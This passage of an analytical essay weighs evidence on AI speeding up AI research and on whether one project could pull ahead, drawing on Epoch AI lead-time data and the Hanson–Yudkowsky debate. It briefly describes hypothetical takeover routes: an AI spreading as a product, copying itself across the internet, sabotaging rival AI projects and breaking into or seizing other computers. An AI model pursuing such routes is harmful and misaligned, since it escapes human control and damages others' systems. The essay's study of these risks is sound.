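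The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and an earlier METR study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. If the fourfold figure is too high, the true gain per point is even further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have added more per point than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

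The twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported in the informal polls described earlier would come closer, though those polls are very weak evidence. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain would reach 15 per cent a point if Anthropic's best internal model scored no more than about 18 points higher.

They also estimate that a one-point improvement is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. But the improvement only helps the part of research that AI does, which Cunningham and colleagues measure by the share of research spending that goes on running AIs rather than paying people and running experiments. With r at 1, the condition would hold only if this share were at least about half. No laboratory publishes the figure. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, though it is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing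 used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

That growth also makes it hard to interpret any acceleration. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI development, but laboratories may have been spending far more on running AI assistants, which could explain part of the acceleration. A share can't keep growing 100-fold every six months, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. To show that the loop sustains itself, someone would have to find that progress kept speeding up after the spending levelled off.

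Measures of how much work AI does are even less direct. On Anthropic's index, Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The index divides this work into 378 categories and weights them by the staff time they take. According to Tadepalli, the company has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any speed-up beyond that would have to come from AI helping people with tasks they still lead.

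Other tests measure the quality of the work. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. The laboratories also report that models outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but often fail at complicated debugging. These are the companies' own tests, and Cunningham and colleagues caution that benchmark problems differ from the real work of training a language model.

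The unevenness could turn a runaway into a temporary spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half, and further progress would depend on the other process. Some processes also leave little room for improvement. If a program already uses half the theoretical capacity of a chip, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

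Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so they expect it to help more with speeding up existing software than with inventing new designs for AI models. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely, at least in the near term, in such narrow abilities than in AI's usefulness across the economy. A laboratory's coding and mathematics models might then improve faster every month while its models for running a warehouse or negotiating a contract improved no faster than before. That could change if the narrow models found a way for AI to learn new kinds of work from very few examples.

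## Whether the first system would pull ahead of everyone else

If AI research does start to accelerate itself, it might do so in one laboratory or in many at once. Fast progress doesn't imply that the first system would stay ahead, although that is what happens in the story of the first artificial scientist.

### Why a lone AI should find a job

Hall's doubts about a lone artificial scientist are partly economic. In the Foresight Institute essay with the calculation about 30,000 researchers, he treats the AI as an investor allocating its resources. Like any other business, it has to pay for computers, electricity and space, so it can't spend more than its profits on improving itself. Hall assumes it spends 10 per cent of its resources this way, which he estimates is 1,000 times the share society spends on improving AI.

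Even this doesn't change his advice that the AI should work as an accountant and buy its improvements. Likewise, an AI that was an expert hardware designer would gain most by selling its designs and using the money to buy better software.

The AI could stop trading once it could match Moore's law on its own. By Hall's figures, it would have to do the work of 30,000 researchers, and buying hardware would get it there in about 17 years if nothing else changed. Hall argues that the AI might get better at making chips, but so would suppliers such as Intel. They could use cheap AI labour too, so their research workforce would grow just as fast, and after 17 years the AI would be as far behind them as it was on the first day.

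This is a good argument against an AI that cuts itself off from the economy, but a weaker one against an AI that trades and still keeps its lead, as successful companies do. AI companies already follow much of Hall's advice, since they buy chips from specialists, sell access to their models and spend the revenue on better ones. But a laboratory can rent out an older model and keep its best one for its own research. Hall also assumes that the AI can buy whatever it needs, but the leader would have to build a better artificial scientist itself, because nobody else would have one to sell.

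Hall doubted that an AI would be unusually good at improving its own code. If programming were so easy to automate, he wrote, programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive. Many programmers now have very capable assistants, which undermines his evidence. But the companies that built the assistants sold them to the public, which supports his larger point.

Tomasik finds Hall's argument one of the more convincing ones against a sudden local takeoff. He observes that many people want power, but they usually go into finance, lobbying or technology instead of plotting alone to take over the world. An AI might behave differently because it can copy itself across the internet. It could first become a product that many people want to install, much as Hall recommends, and later sabotage rival AI projects or break into other computers. Tomasik considers this more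 plausible than rapid self-improvement. It would require only many copies of an AI with about human ability, so an AI could get ahead of everyone without an intelligence explosion.

### UberTool and the computer mouse

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the 2008 posts in which the two argued about local and worldwide growth. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to work in isolation until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

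The closest real case he knew of was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, then led a skilled team that worked on it for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few groups have had such a head start on such a useful technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up.

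Hanson doubts that a few more insights would have saved the project, even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. He thinks useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a brilliant idea and a self-improving loop aren't always enough to pull ahead of everyone else. It is less informative about AI, because his tools helped people write and share their thoughts but didn't do the thinking for them. To explain why human brains had taken over the world when Engelbart had not, Yudkowsky put most weight on how much early success helps a competitor succeed again, and on how quickly it can use its output in its next round of work.

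### A few insights or thousands

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's summary of his position, in which he expected a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. The resulting AI would be far cleverer than anything else around and could soon develop technology that would take people decades.

His reasoning resembles his reply to Chollet about unchanging brains. An AI that understood its own design could improve the part of itself that does the improving, and that loop would run inside a single project. He also thinks small changes in design can have enormous effects. A human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and most of its structure seems the same.

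Hanson thinks ability is made up of many separate pieces. Tomasik quotes a 2014 post in which Hanson says that, in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered more. On this view, a small project would find it very hard to become much better at learning than everyone else, because it would have to get much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. The researcher Anders Sandberg similarly argues that a project needs more specialists as knowledge grows, so a small group could not stay small if it hired them all.

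AI development since then has supported Yudkowsky in one respect and Hanson in another. A single model can now do a wide variety of tasks, without a separate project for each. But the laboratories that build these models are large and expensive, and they depend on chips and research from around the world.

Hanson also objected that Yudkowsky's theory, at that stage of the debate, covered how fast growth would be but not how unequal it would be. He also thought that an AI able to rewrite itself wouldn't necessarily know which changes to make. Yudkowsky agreed about a weak AI, which he compared to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. But he thought few AIs would improve at a speed between hopelessly slow and explosive.

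Hanson compared this to a bad business plan. Suppose a company tests many models of demand for its product, and in almost all of them investors either lose most of their million dollars or soon make billions. The company concludes that it's a great investment even if the chance of making billions is only 0.1 per cent. But very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, so the number of models that show explosive growth is a poor guide to how often it happens. Yudkowsky accepted that most AIs wouldn't take off, but replied that some companies do meet their wildest projections, and named Microsoft and Google. Those two are weak support for a local explosion, though, since they grew over many years by selling to the rest of the economy.

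Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on what makes one competitor win by a wide margin. Hanson listed factors that increase the winner's lead, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices and resources that are easy to seize and defend. He also listed factors that reduce it, including leaked information, shared standards and competitors' need to buy from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added that many groups can use a good design at the same time, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then keep other AIs out.

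The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, whereas the gains from farming and industry were much less concentrated. Hanson thinks information leaks explain much of this pattern. He therefore expects the next jump in growth to be worldwide, unless the barriers to sharing information resemble those between people and chimpanzees more than those between earlier human societies.

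Whether the first system would pull ahead of everyone else may be the most useful way to put the disagreement, because it can be checked. Chimpanzees can't acquire human intelligence by watching people, but AI companies can learn a lot from one another's papers, products and former employees. A trained AI model is also a set of files, so someone who stole them and had enough computers to run them could wipe out most of the leader's advantage in a day.

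### The world's research and the leader's system

Bostrom has a different reason to think one project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Bostrom grants that the rest of the world may have more relevant research capability than the leading project. But much of that capability isn't applied to the leader's system, so the project's own efforts might matter more.

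Suppose the leader does 10 units of AI research a year and everyone else together does 100. If only 5 per cent of the outside work is useful for the leader's system, it contributes 5 units, half as much as the leader's own work. The leader's progress would then depend mainly on its own staff and AIs, although they do less than a tenth of the world's AI research.

Tomasik replies that the argument depends on how much progress a given number of people can make. He mentions Watson, the IBM system that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Building it took about 15 people roughly four years, or about 60 person-years, but they used tools that millions of others had developed. Watson was also a far smaller advance than an AI would need to take over the world. The example is inconclusive, though, because it also shows that a tiny group can do a great deal by concentrating on one system.

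A more basic difficulty is that Bostrom's point also applies to the project in second place, since the world's research isn't directed at that project's system either. His point may explain why each project depends mostly on itself, but not why the second should fall further behind. That would require the leader's AI to speed up research more than its rival's AI does. Tomasik points out that faster thinking and easy copying are available to any wealthy, technically sophisticated group close to the frontier.

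### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI has measured how long each released model stayed at the top of its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

This makes the contest look more open than it was. A company's new model often replaced one of its own, and Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, even one that could be measurement error. According to the release dates in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the leading company changed only five times between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI led for all but 39 of those 635 days.

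OpenAI led for a long time, but its lead did not keep growing. Google overtook it twice for a few weeks, and in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's best released model by less than one point, well within the margin of error. The index rises by about 14 points a year, so one point is less than a month's progress.

Projects further back are months behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four months on average between January and May 2026. That was slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to October 2025. They counted an open model as caught up once the older closed model was no longer clearly better. When they required the open model to score higher, the delay grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven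 months of progress at the recent rate, so four months probably understates the delay.

Other comparisons give similar delays:

- On a test about photographs of furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, as Epoch AI found. A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 with a score between those of the leading models of February and March, which puts it about five months behind.
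- On a different index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had already moved on, and it scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.

Hanson would expect these short delays if information leaks freely. But people did most of the research during that period, so the delays don't show what would happen if AIs did all of it.

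Comparing released models may also understate the lead. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies sometimes keep their best models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. One example is the OpenAI model behind the 722 mathematics manuscripts. If the leader uses each model privately for six months and its rival releases each model immediately, a public lead of one month is an actual lead of seven. But rivals can hold models back too, and then only the difference between the delays is added to the public lead.

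A leader that stopped releasing its models would also make them harder to imitate, because competitors could no longer test them or train their own models on the answers. But it would lose the income from customers, which pays for chips. Hall's argument applies here, since the leader does better to sell as long as the revenue funds more progress than secrecy protects. That could change if its AI became so useful for research that renting it out was a waste.

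### When a few weeks become a large lead

How much a delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a follower reaches every level of ability 12 weeks after the leader. At any given moment, the leader is 1.7 times as able if ability doubles every 16 weeks, and 64 times as able if it doubles every two weeks. The table shows the leader's advantage for three delays. The first is close to the median time at the top of Epoch AI's index, and the last is close to the four-month delay for open models.

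| Time for ability to double | 7 weeks behind | 12 weeks behind | 17 weeks behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 16 weeks | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 8 weeks | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.4 times |
| 4 weeks | 3.4 times | 8 times | 19 times |
| 2 weeks | 11 times | 64 times | 360 times |

"Ability" has to mean something countable here, such as the amount of research that a fixed number of computers can do.

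The advantage stays the same for as long as the doubling time does. It grows only if the doublings get faster, which in the model of research feedback means that r is greater than 1. Take a follower three months behind a leader whose first doubling takes six months, which makes the leader roughly 1.4 times as able at the start. With b at 0.5, as in the earlier table of research feedback, the leader's advantage after a thousandfold improvement would be:

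- 1.1 times if r is 0.7
- 1.4 times if r is 1
- 1.9 times if r is 1.2
- 32 times if r is 2

A weak runaway would hardly change the race, even though it would eventually transform the world, while a strong runaway could turn an ordinary lead into a commanding lead. The published estimates of r cover this range, so people who agree that AI progress will accelerate can still reasonably disagree about whether one project would pull far ahead.

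All these figures assume that the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same speed. It might go faster, because it knows what is possible and can avoid some of the leader's mistakes, or slower, if it has fewer chips or the leader stops publishing anything useful. Outsiders can't calculate this separately for each company because they don't have figures on the companies' private models and research computing.

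The advantage from a fixed delay is also temporary. If progress slows near some limit, the follower reaches the same point twelve weeks later and the large ratio disappears. The leader would stay ahead only if it used those weeks to do something its rivals couldn't undo, such as seizing their computers or sabotaging their projects.

A leader with the power to do this might not use it. Tomasik notes that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 but didn't destroy the Soviet Union. He also thinks advanced AI would allow far better surveillance and control than anyone had in the 1940s, so a country that got ahead might be able to keep its monopoly without starting a war.
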